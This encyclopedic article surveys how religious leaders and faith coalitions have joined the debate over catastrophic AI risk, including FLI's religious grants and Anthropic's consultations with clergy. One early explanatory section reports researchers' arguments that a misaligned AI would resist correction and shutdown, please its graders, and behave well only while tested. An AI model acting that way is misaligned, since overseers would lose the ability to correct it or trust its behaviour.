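# Religious coalitions in the debate over AI risk

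## AI catastrophe and the religious bodies that speak about it

A faith coalition is a group of religious leaders or bodies, from one or more traditions, that makes or signs joint statements on a public question. Since 2023, and especially since 2025, faith coalitions have spoken about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Clergy and denominations have written to governments, signed calls to prohibit the most powerful systems and issued their own teaching documents. Computer scientists and philosophers had started the debate years earlier, and most of its vocabulary comes from them.

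Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do any intellectual task about as well as a skilled person. A superintelligence would far outperform all humans at nearly every intellectual task. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger, such as mass death or lasting loss of human control, whether or not anyone survives. Extinction risk is the narrower chance that every human dies. An engineered plague that killed a tenth of humanity would be a catastrophe but not an extinction. The difference matters for religious texts because a believer can fear such a plague and still hold that God will not let humanity die out. "Doomer" is a usually dismissive term for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause catastrophe, though some people accept the label.

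### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

The simplest way AI could cause a disaster is through misuse. A capable AI system gives expert skill to anyone with access to it, and a few of those people will want to make a pathogen or shut down a power grid. The system could help cause a disaster without malfunctioning, just by doing what these users ask.

Loss of control means any situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or direct an AI system. Developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train a model by adjusting it repeatedly until it scores well on some measure of good behaviour, rather than writing out its goals line by line. That measure only approximates what they want, so a model can score well for the wrong reasons, for instance by pleasing the people who grade it when an honest answer would have displeased them.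 Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the values its makers intend, and nobody has a method that guarantees it.

A badly aligned system that can plan ahead and act on its own will reach its goal more easily, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running, gathers money and computing power, and prevents anyone from changing the goal. Ordinary planning would therefore lead it to resist correction, even without malice towards people. If the system were also a superintelligence, it would be more powerful than the humans trying to switch it off, and they might not get a second attempt.

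Competition makes both dangers worse. A developer that spends an extra year on testing may lose its customers to one that does not, and governments face the same problem with rival states. Each can want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), argued in a March 2023 paper, included in CAIS's *AI Safety Research* listing, that competition affects AI systems somewhat as natural selection affects species. Selfish species usually have an advantage over species that are altruistic towards others, so the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits.

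Critics of this reasoning mostly dispute the part about loss of control. Some doubt that trained systems have the kind of lasting goals the argument assumes. Others expect developers to find and fix faults in weaker systems before failures become more dangerous. Worried researchers reply that a system able to recognise a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. The risk of misuse doesn't depend on any of this, and a person who finds talk of extinction far-fetched can still consider misuse a serious danger.

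### The warning in one sentence

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. On 30 May 2023 it published a statement whose signers declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is 22 words long, according to AIwire's *AI Researchers Issue Warning* (2023).

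The statement had a long list of signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gave most prominence to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and to the heads of three AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, also signed. Meta's leaders did not sign, and DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted the absence of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

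The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) explained in the preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk* that it kept the text short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion. CAIS also wanted experts to see how many of their colleagues shared the worry. An announcement headed *Statement on AI Extinction* expressed the hope of moving the subject into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public treats as respectable. Brevity also had a practical use, since each additional sentence would have given some potential signer a reason to decline.

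The signers agreed on very little. They gave no probability, date or policy, and they did not explain how extinction would come about. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited abuse, competition and unsolved problems of control as reasons for concern in its coverage. In the press release, Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks and said that industry and governments also had to confront the possibility that future systems could threaten human existence.

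Religious leaders were nearly absent from the several hundred signers whom the Center for AI Safety displays on its page. None is listed under a clerical title, and three have some religious connection. Peter Prove comes closest to being a church leader, but he is an international affairs official. He directs the Commission of the Churches on International Affairs at the World Council of Churches (WCC), a worldwide fellowship of Christian churches. Laurie Zoloth is a professor of religion and ethics at the University of Chicago. John Gray Cox, a professor at the College of the Atlantic, also signed as clerk, or presiding officer, of the Quaker Institute for the Future.

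### What a religious document commits anyone to

Prove's signature, like every later text, raises the question of whom it binds. A personal signature commits the signer. The job title beside it identifies the signer but does not commit their employer or church unless that body has agreed. The World Council of Churches (WCC) spoke for itself about a month after Prove signed, through its central committee, the chief governing body between its assemblies. In *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023), the council reports that the committee affirmed widespread concern about the lack of effective regulation and invited member churches to press their governments for swift action. Such a body can usually go no further than an invitation, because its member churches govern themselves.

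A coalition letter effectively represents only the individuals who sign it. Letters such as those faith leaders sent to governments in 2025 and 2026 can show how widely a concern has spread across traditions that agree on little else, but they create no doctrine, and a signer's congregation is free to ignore them.

Catholic documents carry more formal weight. An encyclical is a formal teaching letter from a pope and among the most authoritative documents he ordinarily issues. Church law asks Catholics to give such teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will, which is less than the faith they owe to defined dogma but much more than respectful attention. Catholics have more room to disagree when a pope applies a principle to a particular policy or technology. A doctrinal note, which ranks below an encyclical, explains or applies existing Church teaching. A Vatican department issues it,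 normally with the pope's approval. Both kinds of document bind only Catholics, though they may influence other readers.

Protestant denominations often speak through resolutions, whose authority varies by denomination. Those of the Southern Baptist Convention (SBC), the largest Protestant body in the United States, with about 13 million members, carry relatively little. Local churches send representatives, called messengers, to an annual meeting, and a committee screens proposed resolutions beforehand. In 2023 the committee considered 23 proposals and put nine to a vote, as Perry reported in *2023 SBC* (2023). Richard Land, who led the denomination's public-policy arm for 25 years, wrote in The Christian Post's *Southern Baptist Convention makes official statement on dangers of AI* (2023) that an approved resolution is "not binding on the conscience of any Southern Baptist individual or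 entity", but is a serious indicator of where Southern Baptists agree at a given moment. The 2023 resolutions are therefore decent evidence of opinion among the roughly 12,800 messengers who attended.

### The record before the coalitions

The Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC), the policy arm that Land had once led, released an early religious text on AI, *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*, in Washington on 11 April 2019. ERLC's *Nine months later* describes it as the first set of guiding principles on AI from a Protestant group. About 65 American evangelical leaders endorsed it at the start, according to Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019). They included the SBC's president, J. D. Greear, and the theologian Wayne Grudem. The statement has twelve articles, covering topics from medicine and work to sex and war, and each lists what the signers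 affirm and what they deny.

The full text, which the ERLC reprinted in *The Work of Our Hands*, its guide for churches, does not mention extinction or AGI. The phrase "existential questions" in the preamble refers to what a human being is. The signers expected AI that "will far surpass many human abilities", and they came near the subject of control in Article 11, which rules out giving AI, "even in a highly advanced state", the governing authority that God has granted to humans alone. The danger in that article is that people hand over power. It does not discuss a system that takes power or that people cannot stop. The text comes nearest to catastrophic risk in Article 10, where the signers denied any nation or group the right to use AI for genocide, which is misuse by people.

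The signers also wrote in the preamble that Christians "must not fear the future or any technological development" because God is sovereign over history. In Article 12 they added that nothing people create can "supplant humanity as his image bearers", a reference to the biblical idea that God made humans in his own image. But Russell Moore, then president of the ERLC, said that no issues kept him awake at night like those surrounding technology and AI. Some sympathetic reviewers thought the text was too thin. David Brenner, a founding member of the group AI and Faith, found it strong on theology but weaker on practical problems. Tripp Parker, who led machine-learning work at Amazon, called its treatment of sin in the making of AI somewhat "anemic".

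The Vatican's first major initiative on AI was a pledge that companies could sign. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican advisory body on the ethics of life and medicine, launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics on 28 February 2020. Microsoft, IBM, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization and the Italian government signed it with the Academy, according to Digital Watch's *Call for AI Ethics signed in Vatican* (2020). The signers promised to promote "algor-ethics", the ethical use of AI under six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Because software companies can co-sign the text, it is plainly not Catholic doctrine, and Catholics have no duty to assent to it.

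The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) covers discrimination by algorithms, facial recognition, access to education, and a "duty of explanation" for automated decisions. It does not mention extinction, AGI or loss of control. It comes closest to the researchers' worry in its introduction, which calls for innovation that supports human beings and nature instead of letting them be "gradually replaced by technologies that behave like rational actors". A reader in 2026 might read that phrase as describing the gradual loss of human power, but the rest of the document gives this reading little support, since the remedies it proposes are design standards and schooling. Fortune (2020) expected critics to find the principles vague and lacking in enforcement, and pointed out that Google, Facebook and Amazon had not signed.

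The Call did later bring religions together. On 9 and 10 July 2024, four years after its launch, religious leaders from across the world signed the Call, with its six principles, in Hiroshima, a city that symbolizes what a new technology can do in war. The CAIS sentence had been public for more than a year by then. Pope Francis sent the gathering a message, published as *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (2024).

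Southern Baptist messengers adopted a resolution on AI only two weeks after CAIS released its statement. They voted in New Orleans on 13 June 2023 (Perry, 2023, *SBC passes resolutions on the Great Commission work of women*). The Baptist Standard, in *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies*, described the resolution as probably the first statement on AI ethics from a major denominational body. British evangelicals knew of the extinction warning that summer, since Laver (2023) opened a church newspaper report with it, *Theologians debate super-fast rise of AI technology*.

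The Southern Baptist Convention's resolution *On Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technologies* does not mention extinction, AGI or loss of control. The messengers who adopted it acknowledged possible "dangerous and dehumanizing outcomes" and expected machines to surpass human ability "in particular ways", which falls well short of AGI. They asked leaders in government and industry to develop and regulate the technology "with the utmost care and discernment", but named no law or limit. They described the end of the world as God's act, quoting their confession of faith that he "will bring the world to its appropriate end", and declared that no technology can usurp his power. They wished to approach AI with "eschatological hope", a reference to religious teaching about the end of history and the final destiny of humanity.

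Timing may explain the omission as well as theology does, since the resolutions committee works on its drafts in the months before the meeting. People who believe that God will end the world can also believe that humans could do terrible damage first. When Land recommended the resolution to readers, he wrote of a field full of "lethal danger", a stronger phrase than any the messengers had adopted.

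Churches already had a precedent for calling for outright prohibition, though of weapons. In November 2022 the executive committee of the World Council of Churches (WCC) appealed for a pre-emptive international ban on fully autonomous weapons, according to the council's *WCC statement urges that technologies are placed at the service of people* (2022). By February 2026 the WCC was hosting a panel on AGI. Lund University's event announcement, *The risks of artificial general intelligence* (2026), listed speakers including Antje Jackelén, a former archbishop of the Church of Sweden, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group.

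## How safety groups and AI companies brought religious leaders in

Tegmark had been making his case to church leaders for more than a year when he joined that panel. He is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit safety group like CAIS. FLI has run a programme to win religious allies since 2024. Developers have also been talking to clergy, and some started before FLI did. The developers mostly ask how an AI model ought to behave, while the safety groups hope that churches will press governments to restrain the developers.

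### FLI's case to believers

About 84% of the world's people subscribe to what might be called a traditional religion, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, yet their views are largely absent from strategic discussions of AI. FLI considers the people who do take part very unrepresentative, since they tend either to reject the idea of God or to speak of a god as something humans can create. FLI's first argument is therefore about representation, and someone who finds extinction far-fetched could accept it.

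The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave a more tactical reason when it invited bids for up to $5 million in grants, with a first deadline in February 2025. In the call, *Multistakeholder Engagement for Safe and Prosperous AI*, it wrote that many lawmakers understand the risks intellectually but doubt that the public is worried, and feel too little pressure to act in the face of industry lobbying. FLI hoped that organised groups, including religious ones, would supply that pressure. It has therefore said publicly that it wants churches in the debate both because they deserve a voice and because they can mobilise people.

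The programme's first public products were guest essays. FLI published a Hindu essay in May 2024, then Catholic, Jewish and Islamic ones by the end of September, and a Buddhist one in January 2025. William Jones, who runs the programme, has also written for the religious press. In *God, Humanity and AI* (Jones, 2025), a commentary on a Seventh-day Adventist news site, he told readers not to assume that people in technology were taking care of the bigger risks.

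The early meetings were seminars. On 19 July 2024, FLI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence brought Christian, Muslim, Jewish and Hindu thinkers to Jesus College, Cambridge, to discuss how AI was affecting religious practice and how religious narratives interact with narratives about AI. The following week, Jones led an event in Washington for AI and Faith, a group of technologists, ethicists and religious scholars. There, computer scientists, academics and Bible translators discussed how American churches could play a greater part in the debate.

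By October 2024 FLI was asking for something more definite. At a forum in the Vatican that month, Tegmark urged the Catholic Church to draw a clear line between AI tools that can help people and the pursuit of AGI. FLI's account of the event called AGI a "digital god" that people could lose control of. That phrase presents a technical worry as a warning against idolatry, which Catholics already know how to judge.

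In Abuja the next month, FLI and its partners gathered leaders of the Christian Council of Nigeria and Jama'atu Nasril Islam, a Muslim umbrella body, for three days. The leaders agreed that religious leaders should take the lead in setting Nigeria's direction on AI, including through education and governance, and issued a communiqué. In July 2025 the All Africa Conference of Churches brought 25 bishops and archbishops to Nairobi with FLI's support. Jones led sessions there on what the race to build AGI could do to African culture and society.

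The meeting in Haridwar, in northern India, on 16 September 2025 gave FLI access to politicians as well as believers. Chinmay Pandya of the All World Gayatri Parivar, a Hindu movement, hosted it. His guests included the speaker of the lower house of India's parliament and the chief minister of the state, who met Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In November, Latter-day Saint scholars, technologists and religious leaders met for two days in their church's office building in Salt Lake City. The speakers included Elder Gerrit Gong of the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, one of the church's highest governing bodies. Organized Intelligence, an initiative with FLI support, coordinated the event, and Jones welcomed the attendees.

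### From a meeting to a signed text

A panel in Washington on 21 May 2025, at a conference on religious freedom and business, is the clearest case of a meeting that produced signatures and headlines. Jones moderated, and Tegmark spoke alongside Rev. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, and Suhail Khan, who advises Microsoft on religious freedom. At the same event, Moore launched a letter from evangelical leaders to President Trump. Perrigo reported in TIME (*With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*) that FLI representatives passed the letter to journalists. He named two signers, Moore and Rev. Samuel Rodriguez, while Fox News counted 18 pastors and faith leaders.

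Evangelicals launched the letter at a panel with two speakers from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which also put it on its own website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025). A form there lets other Christian leaders add their names and leaders of other faiths sign in solidarity. More than 30 people are now listed, from the general superintendent of the Assemblies of God, a large Pentecostal denomination, to a man who describes himself only as "Christian and father". FLI later quoted one sentence of the letter to applicants for its religious grants as an example of a moral limit they might propose.

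None of this makes the letter FLI's work. Fox News credited Moore and Rodriguez with leading the effort, and Moore, who founded a public relations firm, already had experience with publicity. The signers also insisted that the United States must win the AI race. FLI wants to stop that race, so it would probably have left that out if it had controlled the wording.

Abuja followed a similar course on a smaller scale, with two national newspapers, the Nigerian Tribune and Vanguard, featuring the communiqué. In Rome the organizer was a priest, Father Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. On 12 September 2025 he assembled a working group that included Tegmark, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The group addressed an appeal to Pope Leo XIV calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, among other limits. FLI presented this appeal, too, as an example for its applicants.

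### Grants, lessons and a network of pastors

The largest published grant for work inside congregations went to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that works with AI and Faith. The Future of Life Institute recommended $242,981, according to its grant record, *Institute for Security and Technology* (2025). The partners promised teaching materials for pastors and imams. AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI* lists discussion guides, short videos and reading lists.

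The two organisations chose to start with nondenominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, because large religious communities there live close to technology companies. They also planned a "civic engagement hub" to direct congregations to public comment periods and community consultations, as they explained in *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025). The lessons therefore have a political purpose as well as a pastoral one. IST hopes to expand to other religions and regions, according to its project description, *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*.

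In *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*, IST staff members Vish and Khan (2026) described the work partway through, after a two-day gathering in Washington that FLI's religion team convened. The guests had discussed the pope's encyclical on AI, published a month earlier, and its call for "digital sobriety", or restraint in using technology. Vish, a churchgoer, and Khan, a Muslim, recognised the idea from their own traditions. But they objected that it treats AI use as a personal choice when the problem also needs national and global policy. They planned to publish their curriculum in November 2026.

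The same $5 million programme paid for a project to "map the Buddhist landscape's potential for AI safety engagement", which is the work an organiser does before recruiting anyone.

The Future of Life Institute then opened a fund only for religious projects, with applications due on 2 February 2026. It offered between $30,000 and $300,000 per project and up to $1.5 million in all. The institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* required every applicant to propose "red lines" of its own choosing, meaning uses or kinds of AI that its tradition would never accept. Recipients may not spend the money on lobbying as US law defines it. That definition centres on specific legislation, so a general appeal to a president or a pope would usually fall outside it.

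Sixteen projects won. Among them are:

- an attempt by Islamic scholars from the Middle East and North Africa to write a declaration of principles for AI;
- a Reform Jewish project to inform rabbis and plan partnerships with other faiths;
- a Latter-day Saint conference whose organisers will also help start a Multifaith AI Council in Utah;
- a Washington event at which New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, will celebrate the encyclical;
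- a plan by a network of about 350 churches in more than 120 countries, figures that fit the World Council of Churches, to set red lines for AI.

FLI is thus helping to create coalitions as well as supporting bodies that already existed.

The Future of Life Institute has also given grants outside these two programmes. Its *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, the initiative behind the Salt Lake City meeting. The Institute for Family Studies, which researches marriage and child-rearing, was due $550,000 for a project called "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Institute for Family Studies* (2026). Michael Toscano, who directs the family institute's technology programme, is a Catholic who speaks publicly about the church's role in AI.

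The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, recruits pastors directly. Its *Faith Leaders for Secure AI* invites them to join as individuals, bring in a church or denomination, or just take the materials, which include sermon starters and an eight-week study for small groups. Individuals who join go on a list of signatories, but they don't have to make a public statement and can stay private and just read a monthly digest, so a long list of signatories would show interest but not much commitment.

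The network's "founding voice" is Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas. In November 2025 he led a discussion of AI risks at his church and spoke to a reporter the next day. Chow (2025) reported in TIME's *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* that Grayston worried teenagers would turn to an AI companion in a crisis and never learn to confide in friends. The Alliance then used the TIME headline on its page for recruiting other pastors. An unfinished version of that page also had a space for a quotation from a New York Times feature that had not yet been published. Campaigns of all kinds use press attention this way, and it doesn't make Grayston's worry about teenagers any less real. But pastors who appear repeatedly in such articles are not a random sample of the clergy.

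### How developers came to the churches

Technology companies were talking to the Vatican well before FLI's programme began. Church leaders and executives from firms including Google and LinkedIn have met for nearly a decade in the "Minerva Dialogues", according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, a report carried by the US bishops' conference. Unlike the Rome Call, the dialogues have no document for participants to sign.

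Google had hosted a meeting that led to a public letter before safety groups used the same method. Shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, it brought together about 30 faith and belief leaders. The Pontifical Academy for Life was among the supporters, and Sajid Javid, a former home secretary, chaired the meeting. Participants then signed an open letter to the science minister asking for a place in the national discussion, according to Christian Today's *Christians join faith leaders in raising ethical concerns about artificial intelligence*.

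Anthropic has publicly done the most to consult religious leaders. In late March 2026 it invited about 15 Christians from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business to its headquarters for two days of discussion and a private dinner with senior researchers. According to Business Report (2026), reprinting The Washington Post, staff asked how to guide the moral and spiritual development of Claude, the company's chatbot. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* reports that they asked how Claude should respond to grieving users and whether an AI could be a "child of God".

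One participant, quoted from the Post in beSpacific's *Anthropic Asks Christian Leaders for Help Steering Claude’s Spiritual Development*, said that some staff didn't want to rule out that they were making a creature to whom they owed moral duties. Others found that idea unhelpful. Some senior employees became visibly emotional about how the work had gone and where it might lead.

Religious advisers also contributed to Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values and behaviour it wants from the model, but it is unclear how much. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion*, an Associated Press report, credits "a host of religious and ethics leaders" with helping to make it. Anthropic's own account in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) is more modest. It says the company sought feedback on the constitution's values from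 people of different fields and traditions, but doesn't identify any passage that a religious adviser changed. By May 2026 Anthropic had spoken with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and it said it did not want to align Claude with any single tradition.

Anthropic describes one experiment that came out of these conversations. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had stressed that other people, such as a mentor who serves as an outside conscience, help a person behave well. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. The model tended to call it just before consequential actions. When researchers built the tool into the model's decision process, they saw "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal tests. Anthropic gave no figures and could not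 yet tell how much of the effect came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The experiment links a consultation to alignment research, though Anthropic doesn't say that any clergy were in that session.

A broader effort began in spring 2026, when the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva organisation that works on problems such as extremism and human trafficking, held the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met members of Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Latter-day Saint bodies. The organisers plan further meetings in Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. Joanna Shields, a partner in the project who worked at Google and Facebook before entering British politics, wants a set of norms that companies will abide by. She argued that "regulation can't keep up". Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took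 part, said common norms are difficult because religious communities have different priorities.

Representatives of Google, Meta and Amazon also went to the Vatican, where they met Church officials in April 2026. Politico described the meeting as part of a Silicon Valley "lobbying push", according to the Center for AI Safety's *The Pope’s Encyclical & AI Betrayal Could Deter Reckless AI Use*. The timing invites suspicion because Leo signed his encyclical on AI on 15 May. Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia (2026) reported in *Pope Leo called AI an ‘instrument of domination, exclusion and death,’* that Vatican officials declined to say who had contributed to the encyclical. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the companies changed the text.

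Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke when Leo presented the encyclical on 25 May. Olah said that developers can't set the ethical boundaries of AI alone because ambition, competition and financial pressure influence them. He asked for "informed critics who will tell the labs when we are failing". He also warned that AI might displace human labour on a very large scale, and he described some aspects of advanced systems as "mysterious, even unsettling".

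### Borrowed credibility and moral cover

A sceptic could accuse safety groups of using churches as a mouthpiece, and FLI's documents offer some support for this. FLI wanted groups that could put pressure on lawmakers, required red lines, and sent applicants to its own position on AI "to assess alignment". An applicant who saw AGI as a gift from God would presumably have had little chance of funding. FLI's religious fund also appeared on an opportunities board for effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the money and staff for AI safety. The notice, *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects*, carries the category "Building effective altruism", although the board may have chosen the label.

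The funded projects fit the accusation less well. FLI listed human extinction among the subjects that applicants might address, but none of the sixteen winning summaries contains the word "extinction". They mention children, family, human dignity and the training of clergy far more often. If FLI meant the grants to spread its gravest warning, the summaries show little sign of it. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, presents the breadth of the alliance as its strength. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders "fighting for the same thing". The newspaper added that the movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

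Religious leaders reply that they have their own reasons to speak. Toscano told TIME that Leo had made clear that the church should address AI. The Southern Baptist resolution of 2023 is better evidence of this, because messengers adopted it before FLI published its first religious essay. Selection is a subtler problem. Grants and invitations go to people who are already worried, and the money then makes their views more prominent. They are sincere, but the number of funded projects doesn't measure how many believers agree with them.

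Critics make the harsher charge that the developers' outreach provides moral cover. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, told the Associated Press that the effort was a distraction at best. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute objected that people discuss how to make AI good on the assumption that companies will build it, when they should first ask whether they want it built at all. Olah's appearance drew similar complaints. Some critics saw it as papal approval of Anthropic, and others thought the company was adding to the risks the Church was warning about.

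Brian Green, a Catholic technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, said some participants in the March summit had also wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. The company was then in conflict with the Pentagon over military uses of AI, and technology allies of President Trump were accusing it of lobbying for excessive regulation. Green found Anthropic's staff "very sincere" but thought they had blind spots, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Can AI be a 'Child of God'?*. Father Brendan McGuire, a priest in Silicon Valley, and Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, also came away convinced that the company's interest was genuine.

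One defence came from Brian Boyd, the liaison to US faith groups at FLI, which has no obvious reason to protect a developer. He saw "some aspect of PR" in the companies' outreach, but also a belated sense of duty and some earnest questioning. He compared Olah's place at the Vatican to a papal audience with a head of state, which acknowledges the visitor's importance without endorsing them.

A company can use a consultation to deflect criticism even if its staff sincerely want the advice. Their sincerity matters less than whether the religious leaders stay free to criticise and whether their advice changes anything. The Vatican has stayed free to criticise. Leo presented an encyclical with Olah in the room. In it, Winfield and colleagues reported, he warned that making AI more moral won't be enough while a small group decides what counts as moral. It is much harder to judge whether the advice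 changes anything, because the only specific result Anthropic describes is the reminder tool, which is still an experiment.

Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, doubts the idea behind the consultations. He argues in ABC News' *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026) that companies looking for moral principles to extract from religion treat it as a rule book, which suits the Abrahamic faiths better than traditions practiced mainly through ritual and relationships. Sam Altman has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. On Keane's account, even a fair average would distort some of the traditions included in it. Anthropic has looked beyond rules to ask how character forms, which partly answers his objection.

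### Who explains the technology

Most clergy can't check what an AI company or a safety group tells them about AI. In its call for religious projects, FLI describes religious leaders as largely under-informed about the technology. Sullivan recalled that Anthropic opened its meeting by explaining its models in lay terms, and the guests responded afterwards. Anthropic acknowledges that it also uses the dialogues to share its view of AI's effects and of what people should do about the risks. Jones of FLI led the sessions in Nairobi. Whoever gives the opening briefing has a good deal of influence over which questions seem urgent afterwards.

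The leaders usually answer that their expertise is not technical. Leo said at the presentation that the Church has no technical answers and doesn't seek to displace experts, but brings wisdom about human beings. The Alliance for Secure AI similarly tells hesitant pastors that they needn't be technologists and that some members joined without knowing what a large language model was. This answer works well for questions such as whether a child should have an AI companion, but less well for loss of control, where the moral conclusion depends on a disputed technical forecast. A pastor can say that nobody should build a machine that no one can control, but must rely on others to judge whether anyone is about to build one.

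Competition among the hosts gives religious leaders some protection, because the hosts contradict one another about what to do and a guest therefore has reason to question each of them. The Vatican has heard from Tegmark, Bengio and Hinton as well as from Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. Latter-day Saint leaders have attended both meetings like FLI's and the companies' roundtable. But FLI and Anthropic agree that AI is about to become far more powerful and could be very dangerous. Someone who relied on those two would hear little from researchers who think that forecast is wrong.

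### What the funding records show

Religion is a recent and fairly small part of FLI's budget. Its grants to IST, the Faith Matters Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies come to about $967,000. More than half of that is for the Institute for Family Studies, which is not a religious body. The religious fund could add up to $1.5 million. FLI spent about $17.4 million in 2024, according to Grantable, a site that compiles US tax filings, and none of its ten largest recipients that year was a religious body.

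FLI's records list the amount "recommended", which may differ from what a recipient has received, because under both grant programmes FLI initially commits only the first year of a multi-year award. FLI also says it may pay through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at another charity from which a donor directs gifts, so its own tax filings might name that charity instead of the church. The dates can also mislead, since FLI posted the records for Organized Intelligence and the family institute in July 2026, although the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* includes both projects.

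Developers have disclosed less about their dealings with religious leaders. Anthropic's account of its consultations gives no figures for travel, fees or gifts, and it doesn't list the traditions it consulted. These omissions aren't evidence of payments, but they make the suspicion that developers are seeking moral cover harder to test than the suspicion about FLI's influence. Even a grant record can't show who drafted a letter or whether a recipient would have said the same thing unpaid.

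Some religious work on AI is funded by neither safety groups nor AI companies. The Lilly Endowment, a foundation that has long supported religious causes, funded more than $800,000 in grants to 12 organisations through the University of Notre Dame, according to the Institute for Ethics and the Common Good's *faith and AI rapid response grants*. More than 160 applicants competed for the grants.

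## Faith leaders' letters to governments

Between late 2023 and December 2026, religious leaders signed five prominent letters and statements about what governments should do with AI. Each involved a technology company, a safety group or an organisation with funding from a safety group. The signers usually asked for much less than safety groups want.

### A request for a hearing in London

Participants in the meeting that Google hosted in 2023 wrote the earliest of the five letters. They addressed it to Michelle Donelan, the British science minister, shortly before the government's AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The signers Christian Today named were specialists rather than bishops: Graham Budd of the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, Philip McCormack of the Centre for Digital Theology at Spurgeon's College, and Nathan Mladin of the think tank Theos.

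The signers told Donelan that AI raised "significant ethical and arguably existential questions". Readers could connect this to that spring's extinction warning and take it to mean human survival, but the letter referred to existential questions rather than risks, and American evangelicals had used the same phrase in 2019 to ask what a human being is. The word "arguably" also left each signer free to choose a meaning. They warned more definitely that "short-term commercial and economic interests" would outweigh long-term social concerns unless religious and cultural groups had a say.

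The signers conceded that they might not be experts on AI, but argued that they should be heard because faith groups and charities already act as "critical watchdogs" over developers and politicians and notice early when a technology harms a particular community. They asked Donelan to give their views due consideration, ensure accountability, support ethical guidelines and help close a gap in people's understanding of AI. The reported requests did not include a particular law or a limit on development, and a minister could have met most of them by inviting the signers to contribute and funding some education.

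Christian Today reported no reply from Donelan. The signers were not relying heavily on one, since they planned to launch their own commission on AI, faith and civil society that December. At the summit, 28 countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. This was a starker warning than the one from the faith leaders who were asking to advise governments. The declaration gave civil society a role in AI safety but did not mention religion.

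### The letter to President Trump

Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez launched "Christianity in the Age of AI" on 21 May 2025 and addressed it to President Trump. They called him the "AI President" and said he was the world's leader "by Divine Providence". Perrigo reported that Rodriguez had spoken at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore had served on the evangelical board of Trump's first campaign.

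The list of signers kept growing after the launch, which probably explains why news reports gave different totals. According to Christianity Daily's *Evangelical Leaders Urge Trump to Form Council on AI’s Ethical Challenges*, Moore and Rodriguez were still inviting others, including non-Christians, to sign before they delivered the letter to the White House. The letter is most fairly described as one by Moore and Rodriguez that other leaders signed, some of them after the news coverage.

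The signers called themselves "pro-science" and said that their own ministries benefited from AI, Fox News reported. They wanted to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" rather than slowing down, with quick progress on powerful tools for medicine and other practical uses. Their main reservation was about "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control", which they rejected.

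The sentence describes loss of control in nearly the words a safety researcher would use, and it is the clearest statement of that danger in the five documents. It does not describe what such machines might do to people.

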